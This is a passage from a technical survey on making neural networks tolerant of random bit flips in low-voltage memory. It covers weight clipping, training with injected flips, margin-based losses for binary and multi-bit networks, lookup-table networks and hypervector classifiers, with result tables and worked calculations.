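Giving each layer its own range brings by far the clearest gain. A few layers, including the first and the last, have much larger weights than the others. With a shared range, a flip in any layer can produce an error about as large as the weights in those few layers.

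The later rows are harder to explain. The sign bit can hardly explain the fall from 40.78% to 17.00% with unsigned integers, although the researchers attribute the gain to it because it no longer matches the sign of the weight once the range is off-centre. Adding 128 to an 8-bit two's complement integer only inverts its top bit, so flipping any given bit would move the weight by the same distance in the same direction in both codes. Their scheme adds 127, which changes little because a flip in the top bit still moves every weight the same way in both codes, except those stored as exactly 0.

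Some of the gap may be due to chance in training. Each result is an average over many flip patterns, but the table compares only one trained network per scheme, and Pyne and colleagues found that the tolerable p can vary fourfold between networks trained identically except for the random seed.

With 4-bit weights and the clipping described below, the error at p = 0.5% was 90.36% without rounding and 7.71% with it. The unrounded network's error was already 90% at p = 0.01% and stayed there as p rose to 1.5%. A curve that flat suggests a fault in how the weights were converted more than sensitivity to flips, although the same network had an error of only 5.81% when no bits flipped.

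### Clipping the weights during training

The second remedy is to cap the weights. After every training step, the program sets any weight above a limit w_max to w_max, and any weight below −w_max to −w_max. With a limit of 0.1, the weights in some layers end up a fifth of their usual size.

The smaller range does not by itself explain why clipping helps, because the weights shrink along with the errors. Dividing both by five divides every class score by five, and the class with the highest score stays the same. Stutz and colleagues checked this by rescaling trained networks. Shrinking an ordinary network to the range of a clipped one did not make it more robust, and enlarging a clipped network to the ordinary range did not make it less robust.

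Clipping helps because it makes the network use more weights. Training rewards confident answers, which require the right class to score far above the others, and a few weights can't produce that gap when none of them can be large.

Suppose a neuron has 100 inputs, all equal to 1, and must produce a sum of 10. Without clipping, it might use ten weights of 1 and leave the other 90 at zero. If clipping limits each weight to 0.1, all 100 weights have to be 0.1. A flip in the top bit changes a weight by about the size of the largest weight, which is 1 without clipping and 0.1 with it. Without clipping, a flip can therefore turn any of the 90 zero weights into a large one. The sum and the expected number of flips are the same in both cases, but each flip does a tenth as much damage with clipping.

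Measurements of signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the average squared weight with the average squared error, support this account. At p = 1%, the ratio was −0.69 decibels for the ordinary network, so the errors were slightly stronger than the weights. Rounding to 8 bits gave 33.6 decibels, with errors about 2,300 times weaker than the weights. Clipping at 0.1 raised the ratio under flips to 2.27 decibels, roughly halving the noise relative to the weights.

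A clipped network fills more of its range, which halves the relative noise. This reduction in noise may account for most of clipping's benefit. In their conference talk, Stutz and colleagues say that clipping has no effect on relative errors, which is true of simply rescaling the weights but not of clipping. Among networks they quantized only after training, halving p from 1% to 0.5% cut the unclipped network's error from 30.6% to 10.6%, and clipping cut it to 9.8% with p still at 1%.

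To test whether training for high confidence matters, they used label smoothing, which trains a network to aim for 90% confidence instead of 100%. With a clipping limit of 0.15, label smoothing raised the error at p = 1% from 13.1% to 29.4%, close to the unclipped network's 32.1%. With a limit of 0.05, it made almost no difference (7.2% against 7.3%), presumably because such a tight limit forces the network to use many weights even to reach 90% confidence.

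At p = 1%, clipping at 0.1 gave an error of 8.9%. Other common ways to restrain a network helped far less. Dropout, which disables random neurons during training, gave 26.9%, and a margin-based loss gave 28.7%. Weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, increased the error to 37.6%.

If the limit is too tight, the network cannot reach high confidence. With a limit of 0.025, its error rose to 7.1% even without bit flips. The extended paper therefore gives each layer its own limit, proportional to the range of that layer's weights in an unclipped network.

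### Training with random flips

The third remedy exposes the network to flips while it learns. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Clip the weights and quantize them to integers.
2. Run a batch of images through the intact network and work out how each weight should change to reduce the error.
3. Flip each stored bit with probability p, using a fresh random pattern, and repeat the calculation with the damaged network.
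4. Add the two sets of changes and apply them to a full-precision copy of the weights that has no flips.

The intact pass keeps the error low when there are no flips. Flips at the start of training can prevent a network from learning anything, so they are added only after it has made some progress. The extra pass doubles the computation, but training took about three times as long. The trained network runs at its usual speed.

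Training with random bit flips works poorly by itself because it encourages a few large weights, which widen the range and make every flip more damaging. With a weight limit too loose to have much effect, a network trained at a flip rate of p = 1% had an error of 14.9% at that rate and 7.4% with no flips. With a limit of 0.1, these errors fell to 7.4% and 4.9%.

### Results for 8-bit and 4-bit weights

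The table shows the test error on CIFAR-10 as Stutz and colleagues added each remedy. The limit is 0.1 when all layers share it and 0.25 when it varies by layer, and the injected flips have p = 1%.

| Weights and remedies | No flips | p = 0.1% | p = 0.5% | p = 1% | p = 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, ordinary per-layer scheme | 4.36% | 6.37% | 24.76% | 72.65% | 87.40% |
| 8-bit, sturdier format | 4.32% | 5.54% | 11.28% | 32.05% | 68.65% |
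| … with clipping | 4.82% | 5.58% | 6.95% | 8.93% | 12.22% |
| … with clipping and injected flips | 4.90% | 5.43% | 6.36% | 7.41% | 8.65% |
| … with clipping by layer | 4.96% | 5.39% | 6.21% | 7.04% | 8.14% |
| … with clipping by layer and injected flips | 4.62% | 5.02% | 5.62% | 6.36% | 7.02% |
| 4-bit, sturdier format | 4.83% | 6.59% | 15.72% | 50.45% | 79.86% |
| … with clipping | 5.29% | 5.99% | 7.71% | 10.62% | 15.79% |
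| … with clipping and injected flips | 5.39% | 5.96% | 7.04% | 8.34% | 9.77% |
| … with clipping by layer | 4.63% | 5.20% | 6.15% | 7.34% | 8.70% |
| … with clipping by layer and injected flips | 4.83% | 5.24% | 5.95% | 6.65% | 7.48% |

Clipping accounts for most of the reduction in error. Once each layer has its own clipping limit, injecting flips during training lowers the 8-bit error at p = 1% by only another 0.7 percentage points, and half of that difference remains when the model is tested without flips.

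Fifty simulated chips were enough to measure these averages. When the researchers repeated the test at p = 1% with a million flip patterns, the average error hardly changed for any of the six networks tested. Clipping also made the error vary less between flip patterns. The standard deviation was about 6 points for the unclipped 8-bit network and 0.2 points for the best network in the table.

Random flips are a much milder test than chosen ones. In the unclipped network, 160 flips chosen by an attacker raised the error to 91%, while about 44,000 random flips (p = 0.1%) raised it only to 5.5%.

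With all three remedies, a network with 4-bit weights is almost as robust as one with 8-bit weights at the same p, and it takes up half the memory. Raising p from 0 to 1% adds 1.8 points of error with 4-bit weights and 1.7 with 8-bit weights. The 4-bit network has only half as many flips, so each does about twice the damage, much as the fixed-range calculation for integers predicts.

Without clipping, shorter weights did clearly worse. At p = 1%, the error was 50% with 4-bit weights and 32% with 8-bit weights. An unclipped 3-bit network failed even without flips, with an error of 80%. With clipping by layer and injected flips, 2-bit weights also worked, although the best versions had an error of a little over 7% at p = 1%.

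### Other tasks and network designs

How many flips a network can tolerate depends heavily on the task. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, a clipped network trained with flips had an error of 0.94% with a fifth of all its bits wrong. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, one of the best networks went from 19.7% error to 23.9% at p = 1%. Networks were more fragile still on TinyImageNet, a harder set of photographs. Setting p = 0.001% there added more than 7 points to the error of a network with the ordinary format, and training with flips improved on clipping alone by less than it did on CIFAR-10.

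The remedies also worked on a large network, a ResNet-50 with 23.5 million weights. At p = 1.5%, its CIFAR-10 error was 11.3% with clipping and injected flips, compared with 91% with only the sturdier format.

Many image networks use batch normalization, which made them much more vulnerable to bit flips. It rescales each layer's outputs with averages stored during training, and these no longer fit when flipped weights change the outputs. At p = 0.5%, an unclipped network with batch normalization had an error of 52.5%, compared with 9.6% when it recalculated the averages from the images it was processing. Stutz and colleagues therefore used group normalization, which calculates averages separately for each image and gave an error of 11.3%.

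### How much energy this saves

The extended paper reports a saving of about 20% with 8-bit weights, with an accuracy loss of less than 0.8 points, and about 30% with 4-bit weights, with a loss of less than 2 points. The 30% excludes what the chip saves by storing and moving shorter weights.

The conference talk gives two operating points for 8-bit weights: an error of 5.37% with an energy saving of about 20%, and an error of 6.18% with a saving of about 30%. In the detailed results, those errors occur at p = 0.1% and p = 0.5%. Tolerating five times as many flips therefore saves only about another 10% of the original energy, because the flip rate rises exponentially as voltage falls. This limits how much even sturdier networks could save.

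These figures come from circuit simulations and cover only the energy of each SRAM access, not arithmetic or the rest of the chip. If memory accesses made up half of a chip's energy use, a 30% saving on them would cut the total by 15%.

The savings also depend on flips affecting only the weights. The same SRAM normally holds the input image and each layer's results, and flips there are harder to tolerate. With flips in the inputs alone at p = 0.5%, the best 8-bit network in the table above had an error of 22.4%, and with flips in the layer results alone, 19.8%. Training with flips in all three places reduced these errors to about 14%, but raised the error without flips to 9.2%. A designer could avoid the problem by keeping inputs and results in a separate memory at a safe voltage, but that memory would save no energy.

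### Tests on profiled chips

Stutz and colleagues also tested their networks on the error maps of the three real chips, averaging the results over several starting positions. The table compares these results with those from simulated random flips. The best network here has tighter limits, based on 0.15, and was trained with flips at p = 2%.

| Source of flips | p | Error with sturdier format only | Error with all three remedies |
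|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 0.5% | 11.3% | 5.7% |
| Chip 3 | 0.5–0.6% | 80.5% | 8.6% |
| Chip 1 | 0.86% | 23.6% | 6.1% |
| Simulated | 1% | 32.1% | 6.1% |
| Chip 2 | 1.08% | 74.0% | 7.3% |
| Chip 1 | 2.75% | 89.8% | 7.6% |

Chip 1 behaves much as the independent-flip model predicts. Errors on the other two chips damage an unprotected network far more than random flips at a similar rate. On chip 2, this is likely because the errors follow columns. Each row of its map is 128 bits wide and holds sixteen 8-bit weights, so a bad column affects the same bit position in many rows. If that position is a top bit, many weights take the largest possible error at once. The remedies still work on these chips, although the network with all three remedies was trained only on simulated random flips.

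Earlier projects instead trained each network on the measured error map of the chip that would run it. To test this approach, the researchers trained a clipped network on one fixed pattern of bit errors at p = 2.5%. Its classification error was 7.4% on that pattern and 61.6% on random patterns at the same rate, which stand in for other chips. The researchers give no figures for moving a network between the profiled chips, but a similar failure is likely because different memory arrays have unrelated error patterns.

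Training on a fixed pattern of flips did not even carry over to a higher voltage on the same chip, where fewer bits flip. An unclipped network trained at p = 2.5% had an error of 7.9% at that rate but 14.1% at p = 1%, although the flips at 1% were a subset of those it had trained with. On the map of chip 2, using only the cells that always failed, the error rose from 10.8% to 85.8% when p fell from 0.63% to 0.1%. A flip that is always present acts as a fixed change to a weight, and the network probably adjusts its other weights to compensate. When a higher voltage removes the flip, those adjustments cause errors. Clipping reduced the error at the higher voltage on chip 2 to 12.0%, but did not eliminate the problem.

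## Networks of one-bit weights and of lookup tables

A binary network stores each weight as a single bit, representing either +1 or −1. In most designs each neuron also outputs only +1 or −1, depending on whether its sum exceeds a stored threshold. A flip always changes a weight by 2, and no bit does more damage than another because of its position. The damage depends on how many weights flip and how close each neuron was to changing its output.

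### Counting the flips one neuron survives

In a neuron with nine weights and nine inputs, each +1 or −1, the product of a weight and its input is +1 where they agree and −1 where they differ. If seven pairs agree, the sum is 7 − 2 = 5, which is above the neuron's threshold of 0, so it outputs +1. Each flip of an agreeing weight lowers the sum by 2, from 5 to 3, 1 and then −1, so no two flips can change the output. Three flips reverse it only if all three hit agreeing weights, which happens in 35 of the 84 possible sets of three.

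The distance between the sum and the threshold is the neuron's margin. The same count for other sums gives the following table.

| Agreeing weights | Sum | Flips the output always survives | Chance of a wrong output at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 4 | 0.09% |
| 8 | 7 | 3 | 0.5% |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 2.1% |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | 8.7% |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 29% |

Buschjäger, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Bit Error Tolerance Metrics for Binarized Neural Networks*, proved that a neuron with margin b keeps the same output after any b/2 bit flips, rounded down. They measure the margin from half a unit above the threshold, so a neuron whose sum is 5 above the threshold has a margin of 4.5 and tolerates any two flips.

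For the average error, Bacellar and colleagues derive a formula for a neuron with binary weights and sum y:

E[(y′ − y)²] = 4p(1 − p) × (x₁² + … + xₙ²) + 4p²y²

For the neuron with a sum of 5 at p = 0.1, the variance is 3.24 and the squared bias is 1. The bias arises because flips shrink the sum y to (1 − 2p)y on average, here from 5 to 4. With a threshold of 0, this shrinkage alone cannot change the sign while p is below 0.5, so sign errors come from random variation around the average. The standard deviation is 1.8 for nine inputs and about 27 for 2,048. A wide neuron therefore needs a larger margin, but that margin is a much smaller fraction of its number of inputs.

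### From neuron margins to output margins

If large margins protect neurons, enlarging them during training might help. Buschjäger, Chen and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Towards Explainable Bit Error Tolerance of Resistive RAM-Based Binarized Neural Networks* by adding a penalty for every neuron whose margin fell below a target. The margins grew, but accuracy fell at every flip rate. Weakening the penalty only made the networks more like those trained without it.

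The failure was surprising because tolerant networks tend to have large neuron margins. In the 2021 metrics paper, Buschjäger and colleagues found this correlation in all three of their main test networks, where training with random flips had raised both tolerance and margins. In networks with fewer than 64 neurons per layer, tolerance correlated instead with a more even spread of importance among neurons. Evidently a large margin in each neuron does not by itself produce a tolerant network. A neuron can reach the target by giving nearly every image the same output, which resists flips but does not help classify the images. A wrong neuron output also does no harm unless it changes the final class.

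Buschjäger, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Margin-Maximization in Binarized Neural Networks for Optimizing Bit Error Tolerance*, therefore used the output margin m, the gap between the highest and second-highest class scores. Flipping a weight in the output layer changes one score by 2, so fewer than m/2 such flips cannot change the predicted class. With a margin of 100, the prediction stays the same after up to 49 flips.

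They extend this guarantee to flipped inputs of the output layer, but there it overestimates the number of flips the layer can tolerate by about a factor of two. All the output neurons share the same inputs, so one flipped input can lower the top score by 2 and also raise a competing score by 2. The overestimate matters because errors in earlier layers reach the output layer as flipped inputs.

The output layer, however, withstands random flips in its own weights far better than the guarantee implies. With 2,048 inputs and ten classes, it has 20,480 weights, about 1,000 of which flip at p = 0.05. If the correct class scores 100 more than another class, the flips shrink that gap to 90 on average, with a standard deviation of 28, so the correct class almost always still scores higher.

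To enlarge the output margin, Buschjäger and colleagues changed the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Their modified hinge loss penalizes the network until the right class scores at least b and every other class at most −b, with b set to 128 or 1,024 in the best runs. Networks trained with this loss and no flips were more accurate than networks trained with flips and the usual loss, up to about p = 0.1 on the clothing images of FashionMNIST and p = 0.05 on CIFAR-10. Combining the hinge loss with random flips in training worked better still. On FashionMNIST, it moved the point where accuracy falls steeply from p = 0.05 to 0.2 in a fully connected network and to 0.15 in a convolutional one, but slightly lowered clean accuracy.

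### A margin for multi-bit networks

The hinge loss did not work as well for weights longer than one bit. When Yayla and Kumar (2026) applied it to 2-, 4- and 8-bit networks in *MCEL*, accuracy dropped substantially and training often failed to converge. They instead modified cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers.

With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the right class's score minus the other's. At a lead of 5 the loss is only 0.007, so further training does little to widen the lead. MCEL subtracts a fixed margin m from the right class's score before calculating the loss, which becomes log(1 + e^(m−g)). With m = 32, the same lead of 5 gives a loss of 27, so training keeps widening the lead. The margin is used only in the loss, and the finished network classifies as usual.

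Before the subtraction, MCEL also limits each raw score z to the range from −L to L by replacing it with

L × tanh(z/L)

This leaves small scores almost unchanged and flattens near the limits. With L = 100, a margin of 32 is 16% of the available range. Yayla and Kumar introduce the limit to stop the network from lowering all its scores together, but lowering them all by the same amount changes neither the gaps between them nor the loss. The limit does more to stop the network from scaling up its scores. Multiplying every score by ten would satisfy a fixed margin, but it would also multiply the errors from bit flips by ten, as in the rescaling experiments of Stutz and colleagues.

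The tests used a different network for each of four ten-class image sets: FashionMNIST, SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10, and Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. For 4-bit weights on FashionMNIST, accuracy at p = 0.01 was 15.32% higher with MCEL than with ordinary cross-entropy. MCEL generally helped the 2-bit and 4-bit networks substantially and the 8-bit networks less. On Imagenette, it made the 8-bit network only a little more tolerant, and the 2-bit network reached only about 60% accuracy with either loss. Among binary networks, MCEL did slightly worse than the hinge loss on FashionMNIST and better on SVHN.

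The average gap between the top two scores grew about twentyfold in the 4-bit networks for FashionMNIST and SVHN, but only threefold for CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, where tolerance of bit flips was also lower. This pattern supports the margin account, but not conclusively, because part of the wider gap could come from larger weights, which would also make each flip more damaging.

Stutz and colleagues had already used weight clipping to make multi-bit networks tolerant of bit flips without flips in training when Yayla and Kumar presented MCEL as the first method to do so. The MCEL experiments include no comparison with clipping or with flip training. It is unclear whether a margin would add much to a clipped network, since clipping already forces the network to spread its evidence over many weights.

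### Fragile parts of binary networks

Reported limits for binary networks differ by a factor of several hundred, largely because few of these networks are binary throughout. To preserve accuracy, many designs keep floating-point numbers in the first and last layers and in the normalization steps between layers. In *ZOBNN*, Ghavami, Shahidzadeh and colleagues (2024) found that flips left the accuracy of one such image network nearly intact at p = 0.00001 but 50% below its baseline at p = 0.0001. The binary layers took up most of the memory and were the least sensitive to flips. A network of this kind with only 10,000 floating-point parameters would have, on average, one flipped top exponent bit at p = 0.0001. Storing the floating-point parameters as integers of limited range raised accuracy at that p by up to 32% in one network and 25% in another.

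When only the binary weights can flip, the limits are far higher. In *Implementing Binary Transformers with Approximate Memories with Permutation Invariance Enabled Selective (PIES)*, Gao, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested two binary versions of BERT, a language model used here to classify text, and kept the scale factors free of errors. They averaged the results of five trials at each flip rate.

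| Model and task | Bits per neuron output | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BinaryBERT, matching answers to questions | 8 | 91.2% | 50% (chance) |
| BinaryBERT, matching answers to questions | 4 | 90.6% | 66% |
| BIT, judging sentiment | 8 | 90% | about 78% |
| BIT, judging sentiment | 4 | 90% | about 83% |
| BIT, judging sentiment | 1 | 85% | about 81% |

BinaryBERT began to lose accuracy above p = 0.02 with 8-bit outputs and above p = 0.05 with 4-bit outputs. Gao and colleagues conclude that coarser outputs make a model more tolerant because the same flip changes the results less. The one-bit version of BIT lost the least accuracy, but it started lower, and the 4-bit version was still the most accurate at p = 0.1.

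Every flip in a matrix changes a weight by the same amount, but some weights matter much more than others. Gao and colleagues ranked the weights by how strongly the loss responds to each. At p = 0.1, restoring only the top 5% brought the one-bit BIT almost back to its clean accuracy. Storing the positions of these weights would take extra memory because they are scattered through each matrix. But swapping matching rows and columns in paired matrices doesn't change the model's answers, so the researchers moved most of the important weights to the front and added check bits only there. For BinaryBERT, this used 7.5% more memory and worked better than a conventional code that used 75% more.

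### Replacing weights with lookup tables

*Differentiable Weightless Controllers* (2025) describes networks without weights, in which each neuron is a lookup table with K binary inputs and a one-bit output. The inputs form an address, and the neuron outputs the bit stored there. With K = 2, the table has four bits and acts as a logic gate. An AND gate, for example, stores 0, 0, 0, 1 for the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11. If the third bit flips, the neuron's output is wrong for the input 10 but still correct for the other three.

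Bacellar and colleagues tested a design from *Differentiable Weightless Neural Networks* (2024). The design first converts the input into bits. Each lookup table then reads K bits from the previous layer, and the tables in the last layer vote to choose the class. Lookups have no gradient for ordinary training to follow, so the training method estimates how changing each stored bit would affect the loss.

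One flip in a table of 2ᴷ bits changes the output for one input pattern in 2ᴷ, or one in 64 for K = 6. Bacellar and colleagues describe this as an exponential reduction in the error per fault. At a fixed p, however, a larger table is no more reliable, because doubling the number of bits also doubles the number of flips on average. The bit at any given address is wrong with probability p, whatever the value of K. At p = 0.1, a table gives a wrong output 10% of the time, compared with 2.1% for the nine-weight neuron with a sum of 5.

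Later layers also receive wrong addresses. If each of six inputs is wrong with probability 0.1, the address is wrong 47% of the time, although the wrong entry may still hold the right bit. The small number of layers and the final vote must therefore contribute a good deal to the whole network's tolerance.

A one-layer example shows how flips affect the vote. Suppose each class has 100 tables, and the right class leads its rival by 70 votes to 50. At p = 0.1 the average lead shrinks from 20 to 16, with a standard deviation of about 4, so the right class almost always wins. At p = 0.2 the average lead is 12, with a standard deviation of nearly 6, and the rival overtakes the right class in about 2% of damaged copies. The average lead reaches zero only at p = 0.5. The lead is an output margin, and flips shrink its average by the same factor of 1 − 2p as a binary neuron's sum.

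### Tables against number-based networks

Bacellar and colleagues ran their comparison on the same four small tasks as their precision experiments. The table networks showed no measurable average loss up to p = 0.0001 and almost none at 0.001. They lost about 2% accuracy at p = 0.1 and 8% at p = 0.2, and fell to chance only at p = 0.5. The floating-point networks were already at chance at p = 0.01, the lowest rate in this test, and the binary network fell to chance at a slightly higher rate.

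The floating-point result adds little, since such networks already collapse near p = 0.00001. The binary network is a more useful comparison, but it differs from the table network in more than how it stores its parameters. The number-based networks were convolutional, so they applied the same weights at every position in the input, and one flip affected many positions. The table networks had separate tables with a few inputs each. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the tables from the effects of wiring, depth and weight sharing.

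The binary network also had not been trained to tolerate bit flips. On FashionMNIST, one of the four tasks, the fully connected binary network of Buschjäger and colleagues withstood flips up to about p = 0.2 after training with the hinge loss and random flips. Its tolerance was much closer to that of the table networks, but it used about 5.8 million binary weights, or 710 KiB, while the table network for that task occupied 8 KiB.

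Small size is one of the strongest arguments for tables. For handwritten digits, Bacellar and colleagues list 6 KiB for the table network and 25 KiB for a binary network with one hidden layer. Three copies of the table network would fit in 25 KiB, and a majority vote on each bit would cut a bit error rate of 0.1 to 0.028.

The reported losses are hard to compare across networks because each is measured from that network's own clean accuracy. Bacellar and colleagues acknowledge that binary and table networks may have slightly lower clean accuracy, though on small tasks the difference need not be large. *Differentiable Weightless Neural Networks* reports an average rank of 2.5 on tabular datasets, ahead of 3.4 for XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees. But as Bacellar and colleagues note, nobody has yet shown that lookup tables alone can replace a large image network or a language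 model.

Their experiments flipped bits in the tables but not in the record of which inputs each table reads. On a reconfigurable chip, that record is also stored as bits, and a flip there could make a table read the wrong input for every image.

### Recovery when nearly every bit flips

Table networks with two, four or six layers became more accurate again as p rose from 0.5 towards 1. When every stored bit flips, the first layer still receives the correct input but outputs the opposite of every correct bit. The second layer then looks up the opposite address in a table whose contents are also inverted. If opposite addresses originally held opposite bits, the two inversions cancel and the output is correct. A third layer would invert the output again, so networks with an odd number of layers tend to give inverted answers.

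The cancellation is only partial because trained tables do not always have this symmetry. A three-input majority table has it, but a two-input AND table has it for only half of its addresses, since the inputs 01 and 10 both give 0. If each pair of layers recovers the right answer with probability 0.9, a two-layer network recovers it 90% of the time and a six-layer network, which has three pairs, about 73%.

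Bacellar and colleagues call the effect unique to logic-based networks, but a binary network with all its thresholds at 0 should show it too. If every weight bit flipped, both the weights and the inputs of the second layer would change sign, so their products would stay the same. The effect has little practical use, because a memory that inverts nearly every bit can be corrected with just a circuit that inverts them back.

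## Hypervector classifiers: the effect of length and precision

A hypervector has thousands of components and spreads information evenly across them. A hypervector classifier stores one hypervector, called a prototype, for each class and picks the class whose prototype is most similar to the input. With one-bit components, every stored bit has the same influence on the decision. The number of flips the classifier can tolerate depends on the number of components (D), the number of bits per component, and how much more similar the input is to the correct class's prototype than to the others.

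### From an input to a class

Rahimi, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Hyperdimensional Computing Nanosystem*, explain the method with a program that recognizes 21 European languages:

1. Give each of the 26 letters, and the space, its own random hypervector of 10,000 bits.
2. For every run of three letters in a text, shift the first letter's hypervector by two places and the second's by one, then combine all three with exclusive-or, which gives 1 where an odd number of them have a 1. The shifts keep "abc" distinct from "acb".
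3. Add up the hypervectors of all the runs in a training text and keep the majority bit at each position. The result is the prototype for that language.
4. Encode an unknown sentence in the same way, and choose the language whose prototype differs from it in the fewest positions.

The majority step makes a prototype resemble everything that went into it. For example, the majority of 10110, 10011 and 00111 is 10111, which differs from each in only one position, a Hamming distance of 1. The program recognized 96.7% of sentences correctly, compared with 97.9% for a conventional method.

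Other tasks need different encoders, but the remaining steps are the same. Thomas, Dasgupta and Rosing (2020), in *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing*, liken the method to the statistical classifiers naive Bayes and Fisher's linear discriminant. All three methods are simple but can fail to separate classes that a better-placed linear boundary would separate. Many designs therefore adjust the prototypes in a few extra rounds of training.

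### What flips do to one-bit components

The calculation is easier with components of +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. The similarity between an encoded input q and a prototype c is then

S = (q₁c₁ + q₂c₂ + … + q_D c_D) / D

The similarity S between two hypervectors is 1 if they are identical, −1 if they are opposite and close to 0 if they are random. Bit flips affect the stored hypervector c just as they affect the weights of a binary neuron. At bit error rate p, the damaged similarity has a mean of (1 − 2p)S and, because S is an average over D components, a variance of 4p(1 − p)/D.

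The margin m is the similarity of the right prototype minus that of its nearest rival. Flips shrink it to (1 − 2p)m on average. Both prototypes suffer independent flips, so the variance doubles to 8p(1 − p)/D. The average margin therefore lies

(1 − 2p) × m × √D / √(8p(1 − p))

standard deviations above zero, the point at which the rival wins.

Suppose an input matches the right prototype in 6,250 of 10,000 bits and a wrong one in 6,000, which makes m = 0.05. At p = 0.1, the expected numbers of matches fall to 6,000 and 5,800. The difference of 200 has a standard deviation of 42, so it is about 4.7 standard deviations above zero, and the classifier chooses the wrong prototype in roughly one damaged copy in a million. With D = 1,000 and the same m, the expected difference is 20 with a standard deviation of 13, or 1.5 standard deviations above zero, and the classifier chooses the wrong prototype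 about 7% of the time.

| p | Deviations above zero, D = 1,000 | Deviations above zero, D = 10,000 | D needed for 3 deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.5 | 17.4 | 300 |
| 0.05 | 2.3 | 7.3 | 1,700 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 4.7 | 4,050 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 12,800 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 37,800 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 172,800 |

All the figures in the table are for m = 0.05. Halving the margin quadruples the D needed.

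At p = 0.5 the stored prototypes are random and the classifier performs at chance, whatever the value of D. Above 0.5 the average margin is negative, so the correct class tends to score lower than the other classes. At p = 1 every similarity has changed sign, so choosing the least similar prototype would give the original answers.

The formula assumes that flips are independent and affect only the prototypes, and that there is a single rival. Each further close rival adds another chance of error. The formula also assumes that m is the same at every length. In practice, the random encoding adds an error of about 1/√D to each similarity. At D = 1,000 that is about 0.03, so a margin of 0.05 is unreliable even without flips. Margins also differ between inputs. Inputs with the smallest margins are misclassified first, so accuracy usually declines gradually as p rises.

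Margins also explain why general claims about hypervectors are more optimistic than classifier results. Rahimi and colleagues state that a 10,000-bit hypervector remains identifiable after a third of its bits flip. This is true when the alternatives are unrelated random hypervectors, because the margin is then close to 1 and the lead is about 25 standard deviations. For an input with a margin of 0.05, the same flips leave a lead of only 1.25 standard deviations, and the classifier picks the rival class about one time in ten.

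### Dense and sparse codes

The hypervectors so far have been dense, with about as many 1s as 0s. In a sparse code, only a small fraction f of the components are 1. Thomas and colleagues prove noise limits for both kinds, but for a simpler task than classification: working out which items belong to a set. Each item has a random codeword, and combining the codewords of up to s items gives the set's hypervector. To test whether an item belongs, the decoder takes the dot product of the item's codeword with the set's hypervector and checks whether it exceeds half of the codeword's dot product with itself.

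For dense codewords of +1 and −1, the set's hypervector is a plain sum. The noise shifts each component by a random whole number between −c and c. Decoding succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ if

c < √(D / (2 ln(2A/δ))) × (1/2 − sμ)

where A is the number of possible items and μ measures the largest overlap between two codewords.

For sparse codewords of 1 and 0, the set's hypervector has a 1 wherever any of its items does. The noise adds 1 or subtracts 1, each with probability θ/2, and any result outside the range from 0 to 1 is cut back to it. This amounts to flipping each bit with probability θ/2. The condition is

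θ < 1/2 − 2sμ − √(ln(2A/δ) / (2Df))

Increasing D raises the limit on c proportionally much more than the limit on the sparse code's flip rate. With 27 items, δ = 0.01, sμ = 0.1 and f = 0.05, increasing D from 10,000 to 40,000 raises the largest permitted c from 9 to 19, but raises the permitted flip rate of the sparse code only from 10.4% to 12.7%.

In the dense case, upward and downward shifts are equally likely and largely cancel when the decoder adds up the products. Their total grows as √D while the signal grows as D, so a longer code tolerates larger shifts. A sparse codeword has a 1 in only Df positions, and only these affect the total. If the item belongs to the set, the stored vector also has a 1 in each of these positions, so a flip can only lower the total. These errors cannot cancel, so they grow in proportion to D, as the signal does. A longer sparse code makes the share of damaged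 positions more predictable but does not reduce it.

The two noise models also differ, since c is the size of a shift and θ is a probability, so these results do not show that dense codes survive more bit flips. The sparse limit is also conservative. Its proof counts every error at full size against the decoder, so the limit can never exceed a flip rate of 25%. But on average, the totals for members and non-members stay on opposite sides of the threshold until p reaches 0.5, provided that non-members overlap the set in fewer than half of their 1s. For very long codes the real limit is therefore 50%, the same as for dense one-bit prototypes. The clearer drawback of a sparse code is its shorter effective length, which in this example is 500 positions out of 10,000.

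### More bits per component

One-bit components discard information, so designers often use several bits per component. In *MIMHD*, Kazemi, Sharifi and colleagues (2021) designed a chip whose memory cells each store up to three bits and compare the input with all the prototypes at once. They simulated it on six datasets, including handwritten digits, spoken letters and motion-sensor readings. They injected random bit flips into the encoder and the part that compares hypervectors, with D = 4,000.

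| Bits per component | Accuracy without flips | Loss at 10% flips | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 3.1% | 81.0% |
| 2 | 88.9% | 4.1% | 84.8% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 5.9% | 86.7% |
| 8 | about 92.6% | 12.4% | about 80.2% |

The last column subtracts the loss from the average accuracy, which is valid only if both cover the same datasets. If they do, the 3-bit version is still the most accurate at 10% flips, although it loses almost twice as much as the 1-bit version, because it starts from a higher accuracy.

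Thomann, Genssler and Amrouch (2022), in *HW/SW Co-design for Reliable TCAM-based In-memory Brain-inspired Hyperdimensional Computing*, argue that random flips poorly model the variation between multi-bit cells. An analogue cell that drifts is likely to end up at a neighbouring level, whereas flipping the top bit of a binary code changes the value by half the range.

The fixed-range calculation for integers suggests why one-bit components tolerate bit flips well. For a one-bit component, the average squared error is 4p times the component's square. For longer integers it is about pR²/3, where R is the width of the range. Components that are sums of many examples tend to follow a bell curve, with most values far from the ends of the range. If the range extends four standard deviations on either side, pR²/3 is about 21p times the average squared component, roughly five times the one-bit figure.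 The calculation does not explain why 8-bit components lose more accuracy than 3-bit ones. A narrower range in the 3-bit version would explain it, but so might the retraining that Kazemi and colleagues used to adapt that version to the chip.

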